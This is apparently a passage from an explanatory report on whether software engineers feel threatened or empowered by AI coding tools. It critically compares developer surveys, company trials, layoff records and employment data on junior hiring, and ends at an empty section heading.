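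Some fears, such as the fear that one's skills are fading from lack of use, may take years to develop. Even the longest of the three trials that Cui and colleagues studied kept Copilot from the control group for only eight months. By January 2024, 64% of the control group had adopted it, compared with 76% of the group that got it first, which left little difference between the groups to study.

The tools also change too quickly for a long trial to keep up. In less than a year, METR's returning developers went from working more slowly with AI to probably working faster with it.

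Now that most engineers use AI, researchers have to take it away from some of them to create a control group. For the 2026 trial in India, the firm removed every participant's existing access to AI without warning. Anyone without AI that day had therefore lost a tool, unlike the Microsoft engineers who had not yet started using one. If Liu and colleagues' findings apply to engineers, people who are used to AI find work more boring without it. Researchers who measured mood in such a trial could find that engineers with AI were much happier, even if AI had made nobody happier than before they started using it.

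## Large open surveys since 2023, set against employment records

Large surveys can pick up fears that a trial misses when both of its groups share them, and repeating a survey every year can show whether those fears are growing. The best known, Stack Overflow's, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries in its latest edition (Stack Overflow, 2026). The respondents include students, freelancers and people without a job, whom company trials leave out.

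### Three years of job satisfaction

In 2026, 22% of the 18,876 people who answered the job satisfaction question were happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 33% were not happy. This is a decline from 2025, as Stack Overflow reports, but the results look much like those of 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy at work | 20% | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| Complacent at work | almost half | 47.1% | 45.1% |
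| Not happy at work | about a third | 28.4% | 32.6% |

The rougher 2024 figures come from ShiftMag's *80% of developers are unhappy*, whose headline counts complacent people as unhappy. The article also says the "not happy" third actively hate their jobs, which is much stronger than the answer they chose.

Over these three years the typical tool changed from a chat assistant to an agent, while the share of happy respondents rose by about four points and then fell by two. Satisfaction also depends on much besides AI. When Stack Overflow (2025) asked people to rank what made them satisfied, autonomy, pay and solving real-world problems ranked highest and job stability ranked sixth. Stack Overflow thought pay rises probably explained the 2025 improvement, so the 2026 fall could also have a cause unrelated to AI.

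Stack Overflow reported that the share of respondents with a favourable attitude to AI fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, while the unfavourable share rose from 6% to 20%. In 2026, the favourable share recovered slightly to 62% and the unfavourable share was 22%, but respondents liked their jobs slightly less than the year before. If AI tools made engineers feel empowered, we would expect both favourable attitudes and job satisfaction to rise, although a worse job market could hide a modest benefit from the tools.

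The share of people working in a company of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5%, which Stack Overflow saw as a more hopeful sign, suggesting that agents were helping developers work on their own. Part of that rise probably comes from a change in who answered the question. In 2025, about 6,700 respondents were self-employed, but only about 1,100 chose "Just me" as the size of their employer, which suggests that the question went mostly to employees. Stack Overflow also notes that the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people was about the same in both years. Even a real rise would be ambiguous, because it would include both people who left a job to build something with agents and people who couldn't find another job after a layoff.

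### Is AI a threat to your job?

Satisfaction is at best an indirect measure of fear, but Stack Overflow also asks people directly whether AI is a threat to their current job. In 2025, 15% of the 36,000 people who answered said yes and 21% weren't sure. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) treats the fall in "no" answers, from 68% to 64% in a year, as a loss of confidence.

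Chance alone can't explain a four-point fall, since the margin of error in a random sample of 36,000 people would be about half a point. A change in who took part is a more serious possibility, because answers differ between groups. In 2024, 70% of professional developers saw no threat, compared with 58% of people learning to code, according to ShiftMag.

Learners were 12 points less likely than professionals to answer "no", so their share of respondents would have had to rise by about 33 points to explain the four-point fall. It did not rise that much, since only 9% of respondents in 2025 were students. Some of the fall is therefore probably a real change of opinion, unless the mix of respondents changed in some other way, such as by country or by how much they use AI.

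Even so, most respondents were not worried. The share with a favourable view of AI fell by 12 points in the year when the share who saw no threat to their job fell by four, so many people must have soured on AI for reasons other than fear of being replaced. Stack Overflow attributed learners' worsening opinions to inaccurate, incomplete or confusing answers.

The overview of the 2026 results covers satisfaction and attitudes to AI but gives no figure for the threat question, so the clearest trend runs from 2024 to 2025. Extending it to 2026 would take some care, because Our World in Data now counts people who create code as a primary part of their job instead of developers by profession, and the two groups differ slightly. A scientist who writes programs to analyse data belongs to the new group without being a developer by profession, while an engineer who spends the day directing agents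 might hesitate to say that they "create" code.

Comparing all respondents avoids the problem of definitions, though the mix of people may still have changed. For professionals, a change of a point or two in 2026 would be weak evidence of a change in mood, because the choice of group alone shifted the 2024 result by two points.

Changes to the answer options can create an even larger false trend. Stack Overflow reports that the share of people with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026, and calls this a huge increase. But in 2025 people rated their trust on a scale with a neutral midpoint. In 2026 almost half chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which many sceptics could have agreed with a year earlier. Comparing fear across years also requires checking for such changes.

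### Thirty thousand volunteers

Every open survey, however large, is subject to *self-selection*, the distortion that arises when people decide for themselves whether to answer. The OECD's AI observatory, which uses Stack Overflow's data to track AI developers, notes in *Stack Overflow Survey* that respondents are likely to be highly engaged in the site's community.

The invitation may also influence who takes part. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) asked whether readers were "AI-pilled, curious or wary, or sharpening pitchforks as a neo-Luddite" and encouraged them to share the survey as widely as they could. An engineer with strong views on AI has more reason to respond than one who hardly thinks about it. The survey software is also unavailable in a few countries, including Iran and Cuba.

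Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of a million engineers fear for their jobs. If 6% of the worried engineers answer a survey and only 3% of the others do, 12,000 of the 36,000 respondents, or 33%, will be worried. The large sample makes that figure precise, but it is still 13 points too high. If the response rate among worried engineers fell to 5% the following year, the result would drop to 29% even if nobody had changed their mind. The bias could also go the other way, since some anxious people would rather not spend half an hour answering questions about AI.

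The number of responses fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to fewer than 31,000 in 2026. AI is one plausible reason. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Engineers who have stopped visiting because an agent answers their questions are less likely to see the invitation, and they may be among the heaviest users of AI.

Some people also drop out partway through the 103 questions. About 61% of the respondents in 2026 answered the question on job satisfaction, but only 47% answered the one on attitudes to AI. If those who stopped early cared less about AI, the results exaggerate how strongly developers feel about it.

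Organisers can correct for some of this by *weighting*, which means counting people from over-represented groups a little less. The software company JetBrains does this in its own developer survey. Its *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025) describes multiplying one group's share of the responses by 0.9, and warns that unexpected fluctuations remain possible. Weighting works for traits that organisers know about, such as country or preferred programming language, but they can't weight answers by fear of AI because nobody knows how many engineers in the whole profession are afraid of it.

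### "Amplified" and "shaken"

Segal and Rachitsky surveyed technology workers and claimed in Lenny's Newsletter in July 2026 that half of the workforce feels amplified by AI and the other half feels shaken by it. Their figures support the claim about feeling amplified better than the claim about feeling shaken.

| How working with AI has changed people's view of themselves as professionals | Share |
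|---|---|
| Amplified: can do more, and better | 49.0% |
| Redefined: the role is changing, neither clearly better nor worse | 27.4% |
| Destabilized: less sure where they stand | 13.9% |
| Diminished: less essential or less valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

Only 19% chose "destabilized" or "diminished". Segal and Rachitsky's "other half" also includes people who chose "redefined", an option worded as neither positive nor negative. A fairer summary is that about half felt amplified, a quarter saw a change without a clear direction, and a fifth felt worse about themselves.

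When respondents were grouped by the emotions they reported about AI, 41% were "energized", 35% "conflicted", 12% "disoriented" and 12% "resentful". The most common negative feeling was exhaustion, not a sense of being obsolete, and even most of the conflicted group were curious about AI.

The share of respondents who were at least moderately burned out rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 55.7% in 2026, and the share who were optimistic about their career fell from 54.8% to 48.7%. But many still liked the work, with about 43% enjoying it very much or extremely, 37% moderately and 21% slightly or not at all. As Segal and Rachitsky point out, someone can love the craft, be worn out by the amount of work and doubt that the job has a future.

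Respondents' most common worry about AI's effect on their careers was having to do more work for the same pay. Fewer worried about an unsustainable pace (46%) or falling quality (41%), and losing their job to AI was near the bottom of the list. Some evidence other than surveys supports the worry about workload. Scientific American describes a report by Multitudes on more than 500 developers, in which engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests and submitted 19.6% more code outside their usual hours. The report doesn't prove that AI caused the longer hours, and Multitudes sells tools for tracking engineering work.

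Half of the respondents thought AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent, but they were hardly more worried about layoffs than the rest. The correlation between the two answers was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This seems to contradict the idea that seeing AI take over tasks makes people insecure. However, the respondents included founders, who may hand AI a lot of work but have little to fear from layoffs, and counting them with employees could hide a connection among the employees.

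Lenny's Newsletter is mainly for people who build and manage software products, and many respondents were product managers, designers, researchers or founders, which limits what the survey can show about software engineers. Data analysts and researchers were the most likely to worry about losing their job to AI, at 38% and 36%. Founders were the least worried about layoffs. The two surveys did not follow the same people, so a change in which readers answered could also account for part of the rise in burnout.

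Segal and Rachitsky found that whether respondents felt amplified or diminished by AI predicted their career optimism better than role, seniority or company size did. This is unsurprising, because someone who feels that AI has made them less valuable will be less optimistic about their career. A bad month at work can also lower both answers at once, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused the pessimism.

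### A forced change of career within five years

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) has a sample closer to working programmers. Devographics runs annual surveys of web developers, and 5,463 people answered this one between July and September, rating how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control.

| Likelihood of a forced career change | Respondents | Share |
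|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 1,243 | 23% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 1,422 | 27% |
| Equally likely and unlikely | 1,273 | 24% |
| Somewhat likely | 956 | 18% |
| Very likely | 440 | 8% |

The 26% who thought it likely are a sizeable minority, given how long most of them have probably spent learning the trade. The question doesn't mention AI, though, and "reasons beyond your control" could include illness or a company moving abroad. Miranda Heath, a researcher who wrote the survey's overview, suspects that AI is adding to the uncertainty, and she may well be right, but the answers alone don't establish it.

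By the published counts, 50% of respondents to the Devographics survey were positive about AI, 39% negative and 11% neutral. (The overview's text gives the negative share as 42%, which doesn't match the counts.) The negative share is much larger than Stack Overflow's 22%, partly because Devographics offered four degrees of negative opinion, beginning with "slightly negative", which gave people with mild reservations an obvious option.

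The survey also contains signs of burnout. Of the people who answered a question about recent experiences, 66% reported less motivation or interest in their work, 60% were more cynical and 45% felt less effective. These shares are probably too high, because the published list of answers has no "none of these" option, and the 18% of respondents who skipped the question may include people with none of these problems. Even counting everyone who took the survey, 54% reported lower motivation, but only 12 people wrote in "AI fatigue".

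Heath notes that 62% had been burned out at some point in their career, the same share as the year before. This doesn't contradict the 11-point rise in Segal and Rachitsky's survey, because the career-wide figure still includes people who were burned out in 2019 and so changes only slightly even in a bad year.

### Why estimates of fear range from 15% to 41%

Set side by side, the surveys seem to disagree about how frightened people are.

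| Survey | What the question covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | AI as a threat to the current job | 15% |
| Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | Losing the job to AI, chosen from a list of worries | 22% |
| Devographics, 2026 | A forced career change within five years | 26% |
| Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | At least moderate worry about a layoff within a year | 41% |

Stack Overflow's question is the narrowest because it covers only the threat from AI to the respondent's current job. If everyone who was unsure had answered yes, its figure would have been 36%. The layoffs question covers every cause, and the Devographics question covers the next five years. An engineer who fears losing a contract because the company is short of money, and who doesn't think AI has much to do with it, could be in the 41% without being in any of the other groups.

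The surveys also reached different groups. Stack Overflow draws on programmers who use its site, while Segal and Rachitsky reached many people who don't program for a living. The difference between 15% and 22% therefore doesn't show that fear rose over time.

Questions about what has already happened have the same problem. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 2% of respondents had moved to a new role involuntarily in the past year. In the Devographics survey, nearly one in ten had been laid off within the last nine months. Some of the gap may come from a worse job market in 2026, but the questions also differ. Stack Overflow asked about moves into a new role, which would leave out anyone who had been laid off and was still searching.

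Answers about the outlook for newcomers are equally sensitive to wording. More than half of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents were unlikely to recommend a career in their role to a friend starting out. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of IT professionals in a European survey with 15,729 responses still thought learning to code was worthwhile. These findings can both be true, because coding may remain a useful skill even if fewer people can make a career of it. DevITJobs, the job board behind the European survey, also has an interest in people wanting IT jobs.

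### The layoffs that companies blame on AI

Employment records can show whether the fears have come true. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that AI has not caused mass layoffs of engineers. They consider this strong evidence against the idea that layoffs follow once AI becomes capable enough, because AI is further along in programming than in any other profession and few regulations limit its use there.

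They begin with three software companies whose job cuts made headlines in 2026.

| Company | Jobs cut | The explanation in public | What Narayanan and Kapoor point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (February) | 4,000 | Its founder said AI made smaller teams possible | The workforce had more than tripled in the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
| Snap (April) | About 1,000 | Its chief executive mainly cited AI | An activist investor had demanded cost cuts |
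| Intuit (May) | 3,000 | News reports linked the cuts to new deals with AI companies | Its chief executive said none of it had to do with AI |

Narayanan and Kapoor call it "AI washing" when companies credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. They cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better to investors and others than a shortage of money. At Snap, many of the cuts were in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts due to coding tools should have affected programmers across the company.

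New York State has more systematic records. Since March 2025, companies filing a legally required mass-layoff notice there have had to tick a box if AI was a cause. In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had. If the filings are accurate, AI contributed to the layoffs of 46 of about 25,000 workers, or roughly 0.2%.

That "if" matters because companies fill in the form themselves. A chief executive may be happy to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary but reluctant to tell a government agency. The true share is probably higher than 0.2%, but it would have to be many times higher for AI to be a leading cause of layoffs. The records also cover all kinds of workers, not just engineers.

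Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this gap that executives have fallen for a misleading story about AI. But engineers can still lose their jobs because executives overestimate AI, so fear of replacement can be reasonable even when the tools are not good enough to replace anyone.

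According to the essay, AI won't replace engineers because software work has three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it to the people who need it. AI speeds up the middle layer, but in the essay's view better models alone won't automate the other two. Ruth's knowledge of what a payment system must never do belongs to those two layers. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the employment evidence can only support the essay's claim about the past. In Stack Overflow's polls, the share of people using agents at work nearly doubled between 2025 and April 2026, so employers had little time to reorganise their teams around agents before the essay appeared in June.

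### Jobs that companies never advertise

Layoff records also leave out much of what AI might do to employment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which AI affects employment through slower hiring rather than dismissals. They add that firing people is expensive and that employers lose the unwritten knowledge that makes AI useful.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers. Ten leave every year, and it usually replaces them with six juniors and four experienced people. If it stops hiring juniors, it will shrink by six engineers a year, to 82 after three years. It will not have laid anyone off or filed any layoff notices, and its remaining engineers could truthfully say that AI had not threatened their jobs. The people who lost out are the 18 juniors it would have hired, most of whom will never know it.

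The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study employment by age and by how exposed an occupation is to AI. In the first version of their study, which used payroll records, they found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of more experienced workers in the exposed occupations had held up. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, which include software development, was 19% below that of their peers.

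The update's title is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale. The two sources therefore conflict less than they may seem to, since experienced engineers can mostly keep their jobs while openings for beginners shrink. It is harder to say how much of the gap AI caused. Companies such as Block hired heavily during the pandemic, and a company with too many engineers can easily save money by not hiring graduates.

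This also helps to explain why so few people call AI a threat to their current job while so many are pessimistic about newcomers. Most of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 had a job, and a slowdown in hiring does them little immediate harm. People who had applied for their first programming job and failed to get one would probably call AI a threat much more often, but they would be hard to survey because they have no employer and may have stopped visiting sites for programmers.

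### Which engineers have grounds for worry

Judging by the employment evidence, people looking for their first job have the most reason to worry. Juniors who already have a job are safer than the decline in employment among young developers may suggest, since companies seem to be hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing the ones they have. But they will have trouble if they want or need to change jobs, because fewer companies will be looking for someone with two years of experience.

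Engineers on temporary contracts are in a similar position at any age. When Owen's contract ends, his company decides whether to pay for another year, much as it would decide whether to hire him, and it can let him go without a layoff. Contractors and freelancers in Segal and Rachitsky's survey were the most worried about layoffs but among the least burned out.

Experienced engineers with permanent jobs currently have less reason to fear replacement by AI. Their risk depends more on their employer's finances and its executives' beliefs about AI than on how good the tools are. An engineer at a company that tripled its staff in the pandemic and now faces an impatient investor has more reason to worry than one doing the same work at a profitable company.

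Specialisation may help too. In *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026) describe a skills crisis, not a jobs crisis, with 47% of organisations short of staff in AI and 40% in cybersecurity. The report comes from the Linux Foundation, which sells training and so has an interest in that conclusion. The report's figures also don't show that a company short of security experts would retrain a web developer instead of hiring someone who already has the skills.

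For an engineer like Ruth, the more immediate risk is having more work for the same pay, which most of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents worried about. If two people leave her team of eight and the company expects the other six to make up the difference with agents, she keeps her job and salary but has a third more work.

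## Surveys that test which engineers feel threatened

Employment records suggest which engineers have the most reason to worry, but people don't always worry in proportion to their risk. To find out who feels threatened, researchers compare engineers' answers about AI with their answers about their teams, experience and use of the tools.

*The New Developer* (Hicks, Lee and Foster-Marks, 2023) was the first large survey to test which engineers feel threatened by AI coding tools. More than 3,000 software engineers and developers in at least 12 industries took part.

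The survey's two best-known figures come from separate questions. One is the share uneasy about AI's effect on software development (45%), and the other is the share worried about their own skills (43%). Pluralsight's *The New Developer Research Paper*, a summary of the study, combines them as "43-45%", which makes them look like a range for a single estimate. In a talk the following year, Hicks used only the 43% and applied it to more than 2,400 professional developers. The other participants may have been students or people who skipped the question.

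### Learning cultures and contest cultures

The researchers also asked participants what makes a good developer and what their teams were like. Hicks contrasts two kinds of team. In a *contest culture*, people think good developers are born brilliant and expect colleagues to prove it in technical contests. In a *thriving culture*, people think developers become good by learning, and they care whether everyone on the team feels they belong.

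Engineers who believed in competition and innate brilliance were more likely to report AI skill threat, while those on teams with a learning culture and a sense of belonging were less likely to. Charts in the talk appear to show that 63% of engineers in contest cultures felt threatened, compared with 32% in thriving ones. These percentages seem to be unadjusted, so other differences between the teams, such as job security, could explain part of the gap.

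The researchers' explanation involves *imposterism*, the feeling of being a fraud whom colleagues will eventually find out. Suppose Owen believes his company hired him for his natural talent. When an agent solves in ten minutes a problem he has worked on for two days, he takes this as proof that he never had any talent. A colleague who sees programming as a learned skill might be just as surprised, but would be more likely to study the agent's answer.

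The researchers tested this explanation with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things is accounted for by a third. The path from belief in brilliance through imposterism to AI skill threat was statistically significant. That fits the explanation, but the survey measured all three at once, so it can't establish which came first.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that belief in brilliance correlates at 0.5 with imposterism, and imposterism correlates at 0.4 with AI skill threat. If the belief causes imposterism, which causes the threat, and nothing else connects them, the belief and the threat should correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose instead that fear of AI makes engineers feel like impostors, and feeling like impostors makes them believe that success in their profession depends on brilliance. The predicted correlation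 is again 0.2, so the data would look the same.

### Groups that reported more threat

Racially minoritised developers were nearly twice as likely to experience AI skill threat, according to Hicks. Among them, 56% rated the quality of AI-assisted code negatively, compared with 28% of all developers. The gap between them and other developers is a little wider, because "all developers" includes the minoritised group. If that group made up 15% of the sample, the share among everyone else would be about 23%.

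Racially minoritised developers were highly confident in their coding ability and more likely than others to plan to learn AI-assisted coding, so a lack of skill or willingness doesn't seem to explain their fear. It may have more to do with a thought that Hicks lists as part of AI skill threat, that others won't see the engineer fairly. An engineer who expects colleagues to credit the AI for good work and blame the engineer for bad work has reason to feel threatened at any level of skill.

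Women and LGBTQ+ developers were less likely than their colleagues to plan to learn AI-assisted coding, which 74% of all developers intended to do, and more often felt left out when their teams adopted AI. Pluralsight doesn't list them among the groups that felt more threatened. Employers therefore shouldn't treat reluctance to learn the tools as a sign of fear, or eagerness as a sign of confidence, since the group that felt most threatened was also the most eager to learn.

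### What heavier users of AI feel

The New Developer covered the start of the shift to AI tools. By the summer of 2025, 90% of the nearly 5,000 technology professionals surveyed for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) used AI at work. With so few non-users, DORA's analysis mostly compares people who use AI more with people who use it less.

| What people rated | Heavier AI adopters compared with similar people |
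|---|---|
| Burnout | About the same |
| Their own effectiveness | Higher |
| Share of time spent on valuable work | Higher |
| Pride | Higher |
| Meaning of their work | About the same |
| Feeling that their code is their own | Probably about the same |

DORA's results for valuable work and pride support the empowerment hypothesis better than those of any other large survey. DORA had considered that people might hand so much to AI that they no longer had hard-won achievements to be proud of, or that AI might free them for work they took pride in. The results favoured the second possibility, and people who spent more of their time on work they found valuable also felt prouder.

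The difference in pride is small, however. DORA's chart suggests that when two similar people are one standard deviation apart in AI adoption, their pride differs by less than 0.1 standard deviations. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and a gap of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to above about 54 of them. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget of the year's results in general, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement." The researcher who analysed pride and meaning concluded that AI adoption had "not meaningfully impacted" how developers experience their work.

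DORA's measure of adoption may also inflate the link between adoption and pride. The score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust its output. An engineer who uses an agent all day because the company requires it, but checks every line because they don't trust it, therefore scores lower than an equally heavy user who does. Since trust is partly a feeling about AI, people with a positive outlook on their work may score higher on both adoption and pride.

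DORA asked participants to rank eight skills by how much they mattered for their current job. If heavy AI users felt that their coding skills were losing value, they should have ranked writing code lower than others did, but DORA found no such difference. Heavy users even gave more importance to memorising programming language syntax, which AI would seem to make unnecessary. However, the question was about the current job, and an engineer could consider a skill essential today and still expect it to be worthless in three years.

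DORA estimates a 21% probability that AI adoption weakens people's sense of owning their code. It attributes the lack of a clear effect to developers seeing AI as a tool they control. That explanation may not hold for long, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. Engineers who have an agent write a whole change could feel differently about whose code it is.

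There is little evidence yet of how these answers have changed. DORA's May 2026 report covers the return on investment in AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the DORA report describes productivity dipping during the first one to three months before output rises. If that is typical, the three-week Microsoft diary trial ended while its participants were still in the dip.

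### Why burnout stayed the same

DORA offers two reasons why AI doesn't reduce burnout, even if it takes over tedious tasks and leaves more time for valuable ones. Burnout depends heavily on leadership, stable priorities and workplace culture, which a coding tool doesn't change. Some employers have also responded to faster coding by asking for more. One developer said that stakeholders now expected more work in less time and that a hard deadline from leadership "worries me a little".

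In the second case, AI saves effort, but the employer assigns more work in its place. Suppose an agent saves Ruth six hours a week and her manager gives her six more hours of work. Her burnout score would stay the same, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent had made no difference to her week.

### How the model separates AI from other causes

Engineers who use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways that affect how they feel. DORA's researchers try to adjust for these differences in several steps.

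The researchers begin by drawing a diagram of what they think causes what. In a simplified example, experience, resources (such as tools) and the stability of an organisation's priorities all influence both AI adoption and how effective people feel. The researchers then check whether the survey questions measure what they should, and whether the correlations in the answers fit the diagram. If they do, the researchers use the diagram to decide which differences to adjust for. They then estimate how much two people with the same experience, resources and stability of priorities would differ in how effective they feel if one of them used AI more.

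The model starts by assuming that each relationship is probably small, so that only clear evidence can produce a large estimate. This guards against chance findings across so many outcomes. Each result has an 89% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 89% probability if the model is right.

The adjustment works only if the diagram includes every major influence on both AI adoption and the outcome, and if its arrows point the right way. Proud, energetic people may be quicker to take up new tools, in which case the diagram should have an arrow from pride to AI adoption. The survey can't rule this out because it collected all its answers at one time. DORA acknowledges the problem, and in 2025 it stopped describing its estimates as "effects" and called them comparisons. But the report still sometimes uses causal language, as in its conclusion that "higher levels of AI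 adoption lead to more time doing valuable work".

Job insecurity is one influence the model probably leaves out. DORA cites a research review that lists it among the recurring causes of burnout, and DORA's 2024 interviews suggested that fear of being left behind was driving people to adopt AI. Insecurity could therefore raise both burnout and AI use, but the researchers can't adjust for it because the DORA survey has no question about it.

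In this invented example, AI lowers burnout by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but insecure engineers use it more.

| | Light AI users | Heavy AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who feel secure | 60 people, average burnout 2.4 | 30 people, average burnout 2.2 |
| Engineers who feel insecure | 30 people, average burnout 3.0 | 60 people, average burnout 2.8 |
| Everyone | 90 people, average burnout 2.6 | 90 people, average burnout 2.6 |

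Heavy users are less burned out than light users in both rows, yet the two groups have identical averages overall. A researcher who knew how secure people felt could compare heavy and light users within each row and would find the benefit. Without that information, the researcher would see no relationship between AI use and burnout, which is what DORA reports. DORA's result may have a different cause, but the example shows that a finding of "similar burnout" doesn't prove that AI has no effect on burnout. It also shows how engineers could benefit from AI while using it out of fear.

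### Juniors and seniors

Hicks found that AI skill threat was not "an experience thing". This is surprising because Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower junior engineers' pay and raise senior engineers' pay, and people learning to code are more likely than professionals to see AI as a threat to their jobs. Part of the explanation may be that Hicks asked about skills rather than jobs. Senior engineers have more skills that could become obsolete and have spent years building them, so they can worry about their skills as much as juniors do while worrying less about their jobs.

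The finding also comes from 2023, when junior and senior engineers both had to imagine what AI would do to their skills. Now that agents can do many of the tasks that companies used to give beginners, their answers might differ more clearly by experience.

More recent surveys suggest that worry about careers is widespread, though they don't show which engineers worry most. Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*, reports that the software company Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Nearly half believed that AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten thought it was already harming their own progression. As in other surveys, engineers were more pessimistic about the occupation than about their own prospects.

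Respondents blamed a lack of hands-on learning, which mainly affects juniors, and a squeeze on mid-career developers. Someone with five or ten years' experience may be too expensive for the routine work that agents now do but not yet senior enough to lead a system's design. Comparing only juniors and seniors would miss this group, which could be more anxious than either.

Another survey, reported by IT Brief UK, asked junior developers which task they felt least confident doing without AI, and 24% chose writing code from scratch. This is weak evidence that they depend on AI, because even a junior who was good at every task would have had to pick one. Their views on hiring are more informative. Only 5% thought writing clean code was the most important skill for getting hired, while 48% chose problem-solving and analytical thinking.

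If juniors no longer see writing code as the core of the job, they may feel less threat to their identity when an agent writes it, but they could still fear not finding a job. LeadDev's *Do junior devs still have a path to senior roles* (2025) connects juniors' growing uncertainty to the shrinking supply of routine coding tasks and a tighter job market. Engineers who learned the job by doing those tasks also lose something valuable when the tasks disappear, but beginners lose the usual way into the profession.

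### When employers expect engineers to use AI

Self-determination theory suggests that engineers will react better to AI if they choose to use it. The DORA survey could have tested this, because it asked how far people felt that using AI at work was mandatory. However, DORA's analysis combines how strongly people feel their employer expects them to use AI with support for experimenting, clarity about which tools they may use, and whether the company's AI policy applies to them. The combined score measures how clearly the company has communicated its position on AI.

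Where the score was high, AI adoption was more strongly linked to feeling effective and to having less friction at work, such as fewer unnecessary manual steps. This seems to be good news about clear policies, but it can't be used to tell whether pressure helps or hurts, because pressure and support both raise the score.

Take two imaginary companies, each rated from 1 to 5 on the four items.

| | Company A | Company B |
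|---|---|---|
| Employer expects AI use | 5 | 2 |
| Employer supports experimenting | 2 | 5 |
| Clear which tools people may use | 4 | 4 |
| Policy applies to my work | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Owen would probably feel more threatened at company A, where he has to use AI and gets little time to learn it, but the two companies have the same average. DORA combined the items because people tended to answer them alike, so companies with such opposite scores must be fairly uncommon. Employers that expect AI use apparently tend to support experimenting too, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the two in the data.

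Being expected to use AI can also reassure people. One developer told DORA that they had held back from trying AI because nobody at work talked about it and they didn't know how their team and managers would see it. This developer might have welcomed being told to use it. "Expected" covers everything from a manager's encouragement to a target that affects someone's pay, and these could have opposite effects on how people feel.

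A company that planned to make AI compulsory could test whether the rule makes engineers feel less secure by introducing it in some departments a few months before others and surveying both throughout. If the departments were similar and the company chose the order at random, any extra insecurity in the first departments would probably be due to the rule. Comparing engineers who chose AI with engineers who had to use it would give weaker evidence, because people who choose a tool tend to like it already.

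### What would show that support reduces threat

In the 2023 survey, engineers on supportive teams felt less threatened. Pluralsight concludes that investing in learning culture and belonging makes developers more resilient in the move to AI. This is plausible, since support helps people see a demand as a challenge, but the finding has several other possible explanations.

Fear may affect how people see their team. An engineer who worries that his contract won't be renewed may stop asking questions to avoid looking ignorant, and so learn less and feel that he doesn't belong. He would report low belonging and high threat, but the threat came first. The two answers may also share a cause. A profitable company can afford training and has no need to cut jobs, so its engineers may feel both supported and safe. A respondent's mood that day can also affect both answers.

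Departures can also distort the comparison if the most threatened engineers on supportive teams can easily move to another role, leaving calmer colleagues behind.

Surveying the same engineers repeatedly would help rule out some of these explanations. Researchers could test whether, among engineers who felt equally threatened in spring, those on more supportive teams felt less threatened by autumn. Such a result would make it less likely that fear had lowered their opinion of their team, but a profitable employer could still explain both the support and the lower fear.

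A randomised trial would be more convincing. A company could assign whole teams by chance to a support programme that includes protected time to learn, regular sessions where colleagues share mistakes, and managers trained to encourage questions. The other teams would get it six months later. Every engineer would answer the same anonymous questions about AI skill threat, belonging and job security before the programme and several times afterwards.

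The trial would have to be large. If 43% of engineers feel threatened and the programme would reduce this to 33%, researchers would need about 370 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming their answers were independent. But teammates share a manager and a workload, so their answers tend to be alike. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers, each group would need 70% more engineers, or about 620 in 78 teams. Pluralsight's 90-minute workshop had 32 participants, far too few to answer the question. A very large employer could run a big enough trial, since the Microsoft trial that measured output with Copilot included about 1,500 developers.

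The researchers would also have to track engineers who left and compare how many jobs remained in each group. A good programme might make people less afraid of AI without making their jobs safer, and engineers deciding whether to retrain or look for other work need to know how it affects both fear and job security.

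## Studies of engineers inside companies that have adopted the tools

Some researchers have asked engineers who use AI every day how their working hours have changed and which tasks they would rather keep.

### From writing code to supervising it

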